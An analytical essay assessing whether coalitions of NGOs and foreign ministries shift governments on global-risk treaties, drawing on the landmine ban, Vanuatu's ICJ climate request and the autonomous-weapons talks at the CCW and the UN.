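# Can coalitions of NGOs and sympathetic foreign ministries change governments' positions on global risk treaties?

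## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. Some treaties deal with global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could severely harm people across the world, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an uncontrolled technology. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) cannot vote in the negotiations or sign these treaties, but many spend years trying to change what governments will accept. Since the 1990s, some have worked in open partnership with governments that already share their aim.

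*How to save the world* (2019), published by Together First, makes a confident claim about what coalitions of NGOs and governments can do. Together First, a campaign network of citizens, NGOs, parliamentarians and business leaders, commissioned Sam Daws to draw ten lessons from past attempts at reforming global governance. Daws is an Oxford-based consultant who had served as First Officer to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. His first lesson is that there are already plenty of good ideas. For most of the large risks, governments have agreed on paper what needs doing, but progress stalls over interests, priorities, money and institutional obstacles. If that is right, progress depends heavily on whether anyone can get governments to act.

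In the tenth and last lesson Daws answers that someone can. "Political will" is not a fixed quantity, and history shows that "smart coalitions" can "move the dial" at key moments by working "discretely" (presumably discreetly, that is, quietly) with sympathetic foreign ministries and with champions inside the UN Secretariat. Daws gives five examples:

- the 1 for 7 Billion campaign, on how the UN elects its Secretary-General;
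- Make Poverty History, which in Daws's telling helped incubate the Millennium Development Goals;
- the Coalition for an International Criminal Court;
- the campaign that led to the landmine ban of 1997;
- a portal, supported by the European Climate Foundation, that coordinated the lobbying of the major climate NGOs before the Paris Agreement of 2015.

Daws writes of the model's "proven success" but offers little evidence for it. The whole lesson is one page long, and Daws says of the Paris portal only that it "has been credited" with raising governments' ambition, without saying who credited it.

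### Where the phrase comes from

Four years before Daws used the phrase, the Commission on Global Security, Justice & Governance had made "smart coalitions" the centre of its strategy for reforming the UN. Its chairs were Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister. Lloyd Axworthy, a member of the commission who had been Canada's foreign minister during the landmine talks, explained the idea in an October 2015 article, *How landmines paved a way for UN reform*, and presented those talks as the model to copy. According to *The Challenge*, a programme page from the Stimson Center, the Washington think tank that took up the commission's work, efforts to build a "smart coalition" for the commission's proposals began in June 2016. So the phrase described a campaign plan from early on, and the people who developed it had reforms to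 promote.

The fullest account of the idea comes from the same circle. *Mobilizing Smart Coalitions and Negotiating Global Governance Reform* (Buitelaar and Ponzio, 2017), a background paper for the commission whose project Ponzio had directed, examined three international commissions of eminent people and two NGO campaigns, for the landmine ban and the criminal court. Both campaigns had won their treaties, so the paper can describe how successful campaigns worked but cannot show whether failed ones worked in the same way. The commissions offer a little more contrast. One of them, the 1995 Commission on Global Governance, had a follow-up plan that Buitelaar and Ponzio consider reasonably sound, yet governments adopted very few of its recommendations.

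A smart coalition is an alliance of NGOs, governments, international officials and sometimes businesses or citizens, each contributing what it does best to one shared reform. In Buitelaar and Ponzio's account, NGOs bring expertise, an appearance of democratic legitimacy and the freedom to shame governments in public, while governments bring money, decision-making power and the standing to call other governments to a conference. Neither can easily do the other's job. The landmine campaigners could not have convened delegations to sign a binding treaty, and Canada would have caused itself serious diplomatic trouble by publicly shaming larger states. Canada is a middle power, a state with diplomatic reach and money but without the military weight of the United States, China or Russia. International officials can lend authority and provide access, though Buitelaar and Ponzio also count obstructive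 senior officials among the main obstacles to reform.

Daws holds that coalitions are effective when they bring in companies along with NGOs, local leaders and citizens. Buitelaar and Ponzio recommend business partners for future coalitions but concede that they were not a focus of either case, so the two best-documented examples don't support that part of the claim. Daws also uses the term "smart coalition" loosely. Elsewhere in the Together First document, it refers to UN Environment, Google and the European Commission building a website that monitors fresh water. The website may be useful, but building it didn't require any government to change its position.

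Unlike Daws, Buitelaar and Ponzio set a limit on the model. Both campaigns had one simple goal and a norm that few governments would openly reject, since hardly any state claims a right to commit atrocities. They expect far less support from governments and NGOs for complicated issues without an obvious slogan.

### Foreign ministries, treaties and the consensus rule

Daws's coalitions work through foreign ministries, and there is a legal reason to start there. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make treaties, allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, but not defence or finance ministers, to perform every act of concluding a treaty without producing special written authority.

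A foreign ministry can have legal authority to sign a treaty without having the power to decide the government's position on it. The Government of Botswana's *Ministry of International Relations* describes the ministry as a "facilitator, coordinator and custodian" of foreign policy that also provides services for other ministries. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* says the ministry conducts diplomacy for the state and advises the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, on strategy. In some countries the ministry is weaker still. Lequesne's *Ministries of Foreign Affairs* (2020) points to Pakistan, where the army dominates foreign policy, and warns against taking a foreign ministry's central role for granted.

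The departments also want different things. A foreign ministry gains from a successful conference because its minister hosts it, its diplomats draft the text, and the country's reputation improves. A defence ministry may have to give up a weapon or an option that its plans depend on. A finance ministry pays for destroying stockpiles, inspections and annual contributions. A campaign can therefore win over the department that loses least from the treaty and still have to persuade the two that would lose more.

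A treaty usually starts as a proposal, which some body or group of states turns into a mandate to negotiate. Delegations then bargain over a draft until they adopt a final text. Adoption fixes the wording but doesn't bind any state. States next sign the treaty, which signals that they intend to join, and later ratify it, which gives their consent to be bound and in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force, and so binds its members, once it meets a condition written into it, usually a set number of ratifications. These stages can differ greatly in length. For the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the UN General Assembly called for a conference in resolutions of 1966 and 1967, and delegates met for two sessions in 1968 and 1969 and adopted the text on 22 May 1969. The convention opened for signature the next day but didn't enter into force until 27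 January 1980, more than ten years later.

Many negotiations run under a consensus rule, which means that a decision passes only if no participating state objects, though some may stay silent rather than support it. A single determined government can therefore block a mandate, a paragraph or a whole treaty, so the others tend to trim the text in advance to what the most reluctant state will tolerate. Under a voting rule, the others can outvote that government, which can then decide whether to stay outside the treaty. This means a campaign needs the support of only a majority of governments where there is a vote, but needs every government to at least tolerate the text where there is a consensus rule.

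### Political will as something visible

The claim that coalitions shift political will is hard to test without a definition of political will. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, quote the political scientist Linn Hammergren, who called it "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon" and said people define it only by its absence. Pedley (2024), in *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a guide published by the UK government, similarly complains that aid donors find "lack of political will" a convenient explanation for why a programme failed. Used this way, the term explains nothing, because political will is inferred from whether a treaty passed. A coalition that was active before a success can then always claim to have supplied the will.

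Post and colleagues offer a firmer measure of political will, which is how far the people with the power to decide are committed to a specific solution to a specific problem. Political will exists when enough of the people who could pass or block a policy share an understanding of the problem, are committed to acting, and back a solution they think could work. They insist that will is a matter of intention, and that a policy carried out is only evidence, after the fact, that the intention existed.

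Outsiders cannot see a government's intentions, and governments have reasons to misstate them. For a test, political will is therefore better defined as a government's readiness to accept the burdens of a commitment, judged by what it says, votes for, signs, ratifies and does. The test should look for position changes, meaning observable moves from one of these stages to another.

| Stage | What an observer can see | Why it might mislead |
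|---|---|---|
| Opposes talks | A vote or objection against a mandate | The objection may be to the forum and not to the aim |
| Accepts talks | A vote for a mandate; a delegation sent | Delegations sometimes attend in order to weaken the text |
| Backs a binding text | A vote for adoption | The text may exempt what the state itself does |
| Signs | A signature on the record | Ratification may never follow |
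| Ratifies | A formal act of consent | The state may have nothing to give up |
| Complies | New laws, budgets, destroyed stocks | The state may have planned the change already |

The later stages generally require more of a government, so they are stronger evidence of its will. They also involve people whom a campaign may never have met. The Developmental Leadership Program's *Inside the black box of political will* reports that protesters marched in Tonga in August 2015 against ratifying the UN convention on discrimination against women, and that ratification then stalled. It contrasts this with an Egyptian coalition that worked on the same convention behind closed doors and had more success. The contrast fits Daws's preference for quiet work, but it rests on only two countries, which differ in many other ways.

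### Telling influence from coincidence

The claim that a coalition changed a government's position involves four separate questions. Did the position change? Did the coalition cause the change? Did the government's conduct change afterwards? And would the same method work again on another issue or another government?

A case from national politics shows that a government's position can change without clear evidence that a coalition caused the change or that conduct changed too. Ghana took six years to pass a domestic violence law after the first draft appeared. Pedley recounts that the opponents during the first two years of the campaign included the minister for women's and children's affairs. A new minister, who came from civil society, then supported the coalition lobbying for the bill. The government's position clearly changed, but it is much less clear whether the coalition or the reshuffle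 changed it. Pedley also found little evidence that norms around domestic violence have begun to shift since. Campaigners in a country that is not about to get such a minister would learn rather little from the case about their own chances.

Whether the campaign caused the change is the hardest of the four questions, and no single kind of evidence settles it. The easiest test is timing. A campaign cannot have caused a change that came before it began, while a change that came weeks after a meeting, following years without movement, is at least suggestive. But campaigners choose when to lobby and go to the governments that look ready to move, so a change would often come soon after the lobbying even if the lobbying had no effect.

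Insiders and documents can show the link itself, for example when minutes record officials discussing an NGO's argument or a draft adopts an NGO's wording. Specific accounts are better evidence because they are easier to check. Buitelaar and Ponzio report, for example, that the president of the 1998 conference on the criminal court gave up on consensus and pushed for a vote after pressure from Axworthy. A historian can check who made that decision and when. But the account shows only a minister influencing a conference president, and leaves open what had influenced the minister. Witnesses' interests can also colour their accounts, since NGOs need to show their donors results and ministers like to say they acted on principle. Axworthy, who writes that the landmine coalition put "effective pressure on wavering states", was in a position to know but was also recommending the method.

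One way to test the claim is to compare cases where a coalition was active with cases where it was absent. The best comparison would be between two similar governments, only one of which was lobbied, or two similar campaigns, only one of which had a sympathetic foreign ministry. Clean pairs are rare because there are fewer than two hundred states and they differ in many ways. Governments also watch one another, so one that no NGO lobbied may still change its position because its neighbour did.

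An election, a new minister, pressure from an ally, a disaster in the news, or a weapon that the army no longer wanted could each explain a government's change of position, and each would leave its own traces. Evidence should count as support for the coalition's influence only to the extent that it would be surprising if the rival explanation were true. A minister's speech thanking campaigners is weak evidence, because ministers give such speeches whether or not the campaign changed their position. Two cabinet papers, one rejecting the treaty in March and the other accepting it in June and citing the NGO's report, would be strong evidence.

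Suppose a mid-sized country's defence ministry plans to scrap an old stock of a weapon because it is unreliable and expensive to store. A year later, NGOs begin lobbying the foreign ministry to support a proposed treaty that would ban the weapon. After eighteen months, the foreign minister announces that the country will sign, and praises the campaign by name. Two neighbours with the same ageing weapon, and no campaign, announce the same decision that year. The timing and the minister's praise both suggest that the campaign changed the government's position, but the earlier plan and the neighbours' decisions show that the government would have signed anyway. The NGOs may still have brought the announcement forward by some months, or persuaded the minister to argue for a stricter text. Either would be a real effect, but a much smaller one than turning an opponent into a signatory.

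## How campaigners win over a foreign ministry

Advocates of smart coalitions cite the landmine ban more often than any other example. It is unusually well documented because officials, campaigners and academics wrote accounts soon after the signing. These often show which official changed position, in which month, and who had been lobbying them. An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on or touches it, sometimes decades after the war in which it was laid. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer such mines. Governments signed it fourteen months after it was proposed, but the campaign had begun four years before the proposal.

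### A campaign that began in the field

In the late 1980s surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a neutral body that treats the war-wounded, began keeping systematic records of mine injuries in Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique. In October 1992 six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. The campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams, had worked on medical aid in El Salvador. In *A Global Ban on Landmines*, her address to the signing conference, Williams (1997) said the work "came out of the field", from people who cleared mines and fitted artificial limbs and saw that this would never be enough.

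The founders of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines kept its structure loose. Any organisation that supported the call for a ban could join and then campaign however it liked, according to Hill's doctoral thesis, *From Outside Contributors to Inside Participants* (2008), which is based partly on interviews with people involved. Forty NGOs joined at a London conference in May 1993, and membership eventually passed 1,200 in 60 countries.

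Handicap International persuaded France early on to ask for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricted landmines without banning them. The restrictions did not cover civil wars, where much of the mine-laying took place. The review opened in Vienna in September 1995, stalled, resumed twice in Geneva and closed on 3 May 1996. China, India, Pakistan and Russia resisted even modest changes, and the United States preferred "smart" mines that disarm themselves. The review required consensus, so the other governments had to accommodate them. Williams called the outcome a "useless treaty".

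The review failed slowly, which gave campaigners months in Vienna and Geneva to suggest that the governments favouring a ban should act as a bloc, and perhaps write a stronger agreement among themselves. Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland began meeting the campaigners privately. By the campaign's own count, the number of states supporting a total ban rose from 14 to 41 during the review.

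### How Canada changed its position

Canada was not an obvious leader. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998), a study sympathetic to the campaign, describes meetings before 1995 at which NGOs and officials repeated fixed positions to each other. The foreign ministry was also divided. Its Human Security Division dealt with the harm mines did to civilians, while its arms control division ran the talks in Geneva and sided with the Department of National Defence.

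In March 1995 Canadian NGOs formed a coalition, Mines Action Canada. Its members had already sent the government so many letters that officials asked them to stop. They also collected more than 50,000 signatures on a petition, delivered them to the House of Commons in bundles of 10,000, and secured regular meetings with officials.

The foreign minister, André Ouellet, was the first senior official to change his position. He thought it was futile to pay to clear mines while armies were laying new ones. David Collenette, the defence minister, blocked a proposal to destroy Canada's stockpile and eventually agreed only to a moratorium on exports. Even the moratorium required some luck, because it came about after the UN mistakenly listed Canada among the countries that already had one and Ouellet urged Collenette to make the list correct. Collenette's officials advised him not to, fearing that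 the foreign ministry was trying to take over weapons policy.

Ouellet then said publicly that, in his personal view, mines should be illegal everywhere. Robert Lawson, a desk officer in the ministry, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, whose members sent the minister's office many letters congratulating him on Canada's new policy. Canada had no such policy yet, but the letters made it harder for the government to deny having one. On 17 January 1996 the government announced that it supported a total ban, and declared a moratorium on producing, transferring and using anti-personnel mines. Mines Action Canada pointed out that the moratorium still allowed use if the need arose and did not cover the stockpile.

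This change came while the armed forces were still interested in the weapon and before a new foreign minister took office, so neither military indifference nor a new minister explains it well. Collenette was still defending the weapon in 1995, and an internal defence paper that campaigners disclosed that September listed an exemption from the American export moratorium as Canada's only important goal on transfers. Lloyd Axworthy replaced Ouellet only after the January announcement. In his speech at the signing, published by the Privy Council Office, Prime Minister Jean Chrétien credited Ouellet with committing Canada in 1995 and Axworthy with bringing new urgency in 1996. The evidence points to a foreign minister who was already troubled by the issue, a helpful desk officer, and a campaign that gave both of them public support to cite. How far Ouellet would have gone without the letters is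 unknown.

Collins finds little evidence that anyone persuaded the defence ministry. Between November 1995 and January 1996 the government in effect shifted authority over the issue from the defence ministry to the foreign ministry, which then looked for military opinion of its own. In March 1996 the Red Cross released *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study in which a retired British combat engineer examined 26 conflicts since 1940. It found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. Its endorsers included two retired Canadian officers, one of them Major General Lewis MacKenzie, and the foreign ministry promoted it as a soldier's view. The study appeared two months after Canada's announcement, so it helped the government defend its new position but cannot have caused the change.

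Something similar happened in Norway. The Canadian Centre for Foreign Policy Development's *Report from the Conference on New Diplomacy* (1999) summarises an account by the Norwegian scholar Iver Neumann, in which the foreign minister faced pressure from an NGO campaign and reluctance from the military. Norway's traditional security policy gave mines a place on its border with Russia. At the same conference, William Maley of the Australian Defence College said lobbying had worked in Australia because the civilian leadership did not consider keeping the mines a fundamental aim of policy. Foreign ministries could win these arguments partly because the weapon was dispensable, which seriously limits what we can learn from the case about weapons that leaders regard as vital.

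### Axworthy's challenge

On the last day of the Geneva review, Canada announced that it would host a strategy conference in Ottawa that October. Officials and campaigners planned it together over the summer, sometimes uneasily. Canada wanted NGOs to take part on an equal footing, but other governments accused it of "selling out to the NGOs" and secured some government-only sessions. The organisers also made governments choose sides in advance by circulating a draft declaration in favour of a ban. Only states that supported it could attend as full participants, and the rest could observe. The organisers had expected 15 to 20 governments, but 50 came as participants, including the United States, Britain and France, and another 24 came as observers.

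By the third day some delegates were talking of sending the issue to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum in Geneva, where any member could block it. Axworthy's officials briefed him on an alternative a few hours before the meeting ended. The senior American representative had already left to catch an early flight when Axworthy gave his final speech. In it he invited governments to negotiate a treaty and come back to Ottawa to sign it before the end of 1997. Campaigners stood and cheered, but many diplomats were appalled, including some from governments that wanted a ban, because nobody had consulted them.

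The speech was less improvised than it looked. Austria had already started drafting a treaty, and campaigners had been suggesting a separate agreement for months. Even so, the political scientist Maxwell Cameron, cited by Collins, judged that most campaigners were as stunned as the diplomats. The speech was also risky, because all five permanent members of the UN Security Council opposed Canada's process, even though three of them said they favoured a ban in principle.

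The deadline mattered because governments could easily support a ban in general terms. On 13 November 1996 a UN General Assembly committee voted 141 to 0, with ten abstentions, to pursue a binding agreement, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. The resolution set no date. Under Axworthy's plan, each government would have to sign or visibly decline to sign in December 1997. In Lawson (1997), *Canada and the International Movement to Ban Landmines*, the desk officer who had sent the fax explained that officials saw the secret of success as the deadline combined with a series of meetings where NGOs and the press could apply pressure.

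### From Ottawa to Oslo and back

The main meetings are listed below. The Brussels figures come from The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World* and the others from Hill.

| Date | Place | Purpose | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | Ottawa | Agree a strategy | 50 participants, 24 observers |
| February 1997 | Vienna | Discuss Austria's draft | 111 |
| April 1997 | Bonn | Discuss how to check compliance | 120 |
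| June 1997 | Brussels | Commit to the final negotiation | 154, of which 97 signed a declaration |
| September 1997 | Oslo | Negotiate the final text | 85 |
| December 1997 | Ottawa | Sign the treaty | 122 signatories |

Canada and Austria organised the process with a core group, the few governments that plan a treaty together. By February 1997 it also included Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Because the members came from several regions, each could lobby its neighbours, and the ban did not look like something the North was imposing on the South.

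Alongside the drafting meetings, governments, the Red Cross and the campaign held ten regional and global gatherings to win support. Hill, drawing on Lawson's later research, describes a typical programme. Local campaigners arranged public events and press coverage. Delegates compared positions, so the organisers learned who was wavering, and went through the Austrian draft so that every state helped shape it. NGO staff trained local groups to lobby. Where possible, the meeting closed with a declaration supporting the Ottawa process. At Kempton Park in South Africa in May 1997, every African state present except Egypt agreed that the Organisation of African Unity should back the process. In Europe, the organisers instead aimed to prevent the European Union from adopting a common position, since France and Britain would probably have weakened it to match their own.

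The Oslo negotiation opened at the start of September, a day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had drawn a lot of attention to mine victims. The United States had announced only on 18 August that it would take part fully. It wanted an exception for mines in Korea, a nine-year delay for states that asked for one, and easier terms for withdrawing from the treaty.

Disagreement over Korea strained the partnership. That summer a Canadian foreign ministry official had told Mines Action Canada that he could "perhaps" understand an exception for difficult cases. Celina Tuttle, the coalition's coordinator, replied, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!" In the last days at Oslo the Americans asked for a 24-hour delay to consult other governments, and Canada supported them. Valerie Warmington, the coalition's chair, who was on the Canadian delegation, alerted her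 colleagues in Ottawa. They issued a press release saying that Canada was accused of "selling out" the treaty to American policy. The United States did not win enough support during the delay and pulled out. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, concluded that the episode had not substantively changed the final draft. Delegates adopted the text on 18 September, and the campaign and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize three weeks later.

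At the Ottawa ceremony, 122 states signed the treaty. Hill writes that Axworthy signed for Canada and another 121 countries followed, and Florini (1998) gives the same total in *The Impact of Transnational Civil Society*. Maresca (2009), in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, mentions 121 states queuing to sign, which may leave out the host. The higher figure of 133 includes eleven states that signed later, before the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999 and closed for signature. China, Russia and the United States did not sign. By April 2025, when Axworthy and Arbour (2025) wrote about the treaty's future, five eastern European members had announced that they would leave.

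### What each side gave the other

The campaign gave officials evidence that they could not easily produce themselves. NGOs had people in mined countries and governments mostly did not, so NGO reports supplied the casualty figures and case studies that diplomats used in talks with one another. Small foreign ministries with few specialists relied on these reports most. Campaigners also commented on each Austrian draft of the treaty and submitted their own model treaty.

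The second was public support, which a minister could cite in an argument with the defence ministry. A poll in spring 1996 found 73 per cent of Canadians in favour of a total ban, compared with 22 per cent of Americans. The third was pressure on other governments. British and French NGOs could campaign in their own countries' elections, which a Canadian diplomat could hardly do. Lawson reports that they made the ban an election issue in 1997 and that both new governments then backed the process.

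Campaigners did most of this work through personal contact, which one described as "banging on the doors of everybody on a regular basis". Rutherford (1999), in *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, found that landmine campaigners relied on telephones and fax machines until 1996 and used e-mail mainly among themselves, although Florini calls e-mail the key to the campaign.

In return, officials gave campaigners money, access and the use of their diplomatic service. Canada's foreign ministry spent two million Canadian dollars on conferences and meetings for the process, and core group governments paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend. Warmington joined Canada's delegation to the Geneva review in 1996, and about fifteen governments brought NGO members to the Ottawa conference that October. At Oslo the campaign was an official observer, with the right to attend every session and speak. Canada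 and its partners also provided diplomatic help that no campaign could have bought. They had their embassies make joint approaches to other governments from shared speaking notes, and told the embassies to coordinate with local NGOs.

It is hard to measure how much the NGOs' side of the bargain contributed. An article hostile to the whole method, from the American think tank the Hoover Institution, cites a survey in which delegates named NGO pressure as the main reason states supported the ban. If this was the survey Canada ran at the signing, it deserves little weight. Collins notes that only 201 of the 2,400 people there filled it in, most of them supporters of the treaty and fewer than 40 from Africa. The faxed transcript and the Oslo press release are better evidence, because they show what particular people did when a government could have decided either way.

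The end of the Cold War made the exchange possible. Until about 1990, middle powers allied to the United States mostly followed it on security, and rivalry between the blocs hindered proposals to give up a weapon. Afterwards Canada or Norway could oppose Washington on mines without seeming to weaken the alliance. Their armies also learned about mines at first hand through peacekeeping, because UN missions had to clear them. The end of the Cold War helps explain why the ban came in the 1990s, but not why Canada led and Australia hesitated, because it came for every middle power at once.

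### The law students and Vanuatu

A smaller campaign involved the same exchange, with far fewer resources. In 2019, a group of 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Port Vila, Vanuatu, looked for the most ambitious legal step their countries could take on climate change. They settled on seeking an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and answers legal questions from UN bodies. The students formed Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and wrote to governments in the region.

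Vanuatu's foreign minister, Ralph Regenvanu, took up the idea and brought it to the Pacific Islands Forum that August, but the forum's leaders merely noted it. The students kept campaigning and helped start a worldwide youth network to press other governments. In September 2021 Vanuatu announced that it would seek the opinion. It hired lawyers and assembled a core group of 18 states, including itself, which drafted the question. Only the General Assembly could put the question to the court.

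The request needed only a majority, but the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023, with more than 130 states as co-sponsors. The United States disagreed with going to court but did not stop the resolution. Ninety-six states took part in hearings in December 2024, and the court delivered its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. It found that states have binding duties, under general international law as well as the climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state that breaches these duties may have to stop the conduct and, where the causal link is clear enough, pay compensation.

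The students developed a specific proposal and became its public face, while the government had the standing to bring it to the UN. The government was already interested in legal action. Vanuatu is acutely exposed to cyclones and rising seas, and in November 2018, months before the students organised, Regenvanu had said that the country was exploring legal action over climate damage. The students' influence is therefore clearest in the choice of this court and this question, and in keeping the project alive through two changes of prime minister before the Assembly acted. Palau had proposed a similar request in 2011 but failed to gather enough support. The second attempt had a much broader coalition, but it also came after the Paris Agreement, so comparing the two attempts cannot isolate what the coalition added. The request also required far less of other governments than the landmine treaty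 did, since an advisory opinion does not bind them and they could let the resolution pass without accepting any new commitment.

### Who gave NGOs the right to speak?

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who had worked on the early landmine campaign at Human Rights Watch, supported the ban but disputed its supporters' claim that governments had listened to NGOs speaking for the peoples of the world. He argued in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2000 that nobody had elected the NGOs, and that the diplomats and international officials who worked with them had no voters of their own at the global level. He saw them all as members of an international elite talking to one another. In his account, officials treated the NGOs as the voice of "international civil society", which gave the NGOs a standing they had not earned and let the officials claim to be answering to world opinion.

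Axworthy came close to conceding the point in 2015, when he listed "the appearance of democratic legitimacy" among the things NGOs had given the negotiations. Where the NGOs came from also supports Anderson's argument. Hill cites an estimate that only a fifth of those at the final Ottawa conference came from outside Europe and North America, although most mined countries are elsewhere.

According to Collins, Cameron replies that the partnership should be defended by appealing to publicity, not participation. On this view NGOs need not represent anyone, because they make governments defend a policy in the open while elected ministers and parliaments still take the decision. Neumann argued similarly that drawing on NGOs' expertise is legitimate as long as the process stays transparent. This defence works fairly well for Canada, where campaigners petitioned an elected government and most of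 the public agreed with them. It works less well for the quiet lobbying that Daws recommends, which the public cannot see. Either way, Anderson's objection concerns whether the coalition deserved its influence, not whether it had any, and may even help explain why officials were so willing to share their conferences.

Nik Hynek, a Czech political scientist, doubts that the NGOs were leading. In *Humanitarian Arms Control, Symbiotic Functionalism and the Concept of Middlepowerhood*, he argues that the Canadian state gave them access and largely set the direction. The Liberal Party won the 1993 election on a programme that promised a broader definition of security and more public involvement in foreign policy. The new government then brought NGOs into formal consultations, used their knowledge as its own and paid for many of their activities. When the Geneva review failed, Axworthy, not Mines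 Action Canada, moved the effort to a fast track outside the UN. The ban also strengthened Canada's reputation as an effective middle power. Hynek calls the relationship a symbiosis, in which the government gave up some tasks but no real power.

This is a useful correction to accounts in which citizens defeated the state, and Axworthy's surprise speech fits it well. But although the state decided when NGOs could take part and what they could spend, it doesn't seem to have decided what they asked for. The international campaign began a year before the Liberals took office, and the government it was supposedly working with resisted a ban until the end of 1995. Hynek accepts that Canada's position shifted because NGOs presented mines as a humanitarian problem. Campaigners were also suggesting a separate agreement among willing states months before Axworthy proposed one. In the final hours at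 Oslo, a member of Canada's own delegation prompted a press release against the government, which a government firmly steering its NGO partners would probably not have allowed. Hynek, who interviewed officials and campaigners in Ottawa in 2006, says in a footnote that the evidence does not suggest the government had co-opted the campaigners.

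## Moving talks to a forum where no single state can block

When Axworthy invited governments back to Ottawa in 1996, he also moved the landmine talks out of a forum where any one government could block them. A campaign that has won over a few foreign ministries has to decide with them where to negotiate, and that choice can matter more than gaining another dozen supporters. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have had a majority for years, yet they are still negotiating in the forum the landmine campaigners gave up on.

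### What one objection can do

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argues for moving talks out of the CCW and treats the consensus rule as the main obstacle to progress.

Under this rule, a proposal can be likely to fail even when each state is very unlikely to block it. Suppose each of the 128 states has a 1 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, whatever the others do. The probability that none of them blocks it is 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent. If each state's chance of blocking is 2 per cent, the probability falls to about 8 per cent.

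Under a two-thirds rule, with all 128 states voting, 43 opponents would be needed to defeat the same proposal. Even if each state had a 10 per cent chance of opposing it, about 13 would do so on average, and the proposal would almost certainly pass. With the same chance of opposition under consensus, it would pass about once in 720,000 attempts.

Allies coordinate, so unanimity is somewhat more likely than a calculation that treats governments as independent would suggest. But some states are much more likely to block than others. A state that is building a weapon may be nearly certain to object to a ban on it, and its objection is enough even if the other 127 states support the ban. Human Rights Watch says powerful states can object without much hesitation, while smaller ones worry about alienating important allies. In practice, the consensus rule therefore gives a veto mainly to powerful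 states. They can use it more than once, since delegates need consensus on the agenda, the mandate and the final text.

When willing states convene their own talks, they can agree in advance to decide by vote. The landmine and cluster munition negotiators both adopted a two-thirds rule for matters of substance but never had to use it. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote kept delegations flexible. That is plausible, but both processes also required governments to endorse the aim before they could take full part in the final negotiation. The likeliest objectors had mostly stayed away or come as observers, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the voting rule and how much from limiting who took part. The 2017 conference on the nuclear weapons ban is the clearest evidence for the rule itself, because one state voted against the text and would have blocked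 it under consensus.

### The campaign against killer robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and Human Rights Watch, one of the six founders of the landmine campaign, is a leading member. Campaigners want a treaty that prohibits systems that target people or inherently lack meaningful human control, and regulates the rest. They argue that machines cannot exercise the judgement the laws of war require, and that nobody could properly be held to account when an autonomous weapon kills someone.

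CCW members began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014. Human Rights Watch (2019) warned them that if they did not negotiate a treaty, "those states keen to adopt one will move down another path". The members did not negotiate one, but the states that wanted a treaty stayed in the talks. At the review conference of December 2021, most governments called for binding rules, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed them. The conference could agree only that a group of experts would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

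In 2022 a single government was able to disrupt the experts' meetings through procedure alone. In March Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. The group lost two of its five days and spent the other three in informal sessions with no procedural standing. In July Russia and India interrupted an NGO's statement to argue that civil society had no right to comment on the draft report. Several governments, including the United States, defended the NGO, and the chair let it continue.

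Support for a treaty kept growing outside the CCW talks. In February 2023 nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed a communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, which Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed in Geneva the following month. Later that year CCW members told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring team, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view.

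The experts agreed on their elements in September 2026, but only after American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened provisions that most others supported. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes someone familiar with the session who called it "death by a thousand paper cuts". Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but his reports from Geneva are the most detailed account of that autumn's negotiations.

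### Votes in New York

Supporters had meanwhile taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly passed its second resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The resolution set up consultations in New York in 2025. The British NGO Article 36, in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed a discussion open to all states, not just the CCW's members, and hoped it would cover human rights and ethics. It also acknowledged that some had wanted a more formal step towards negotiations.

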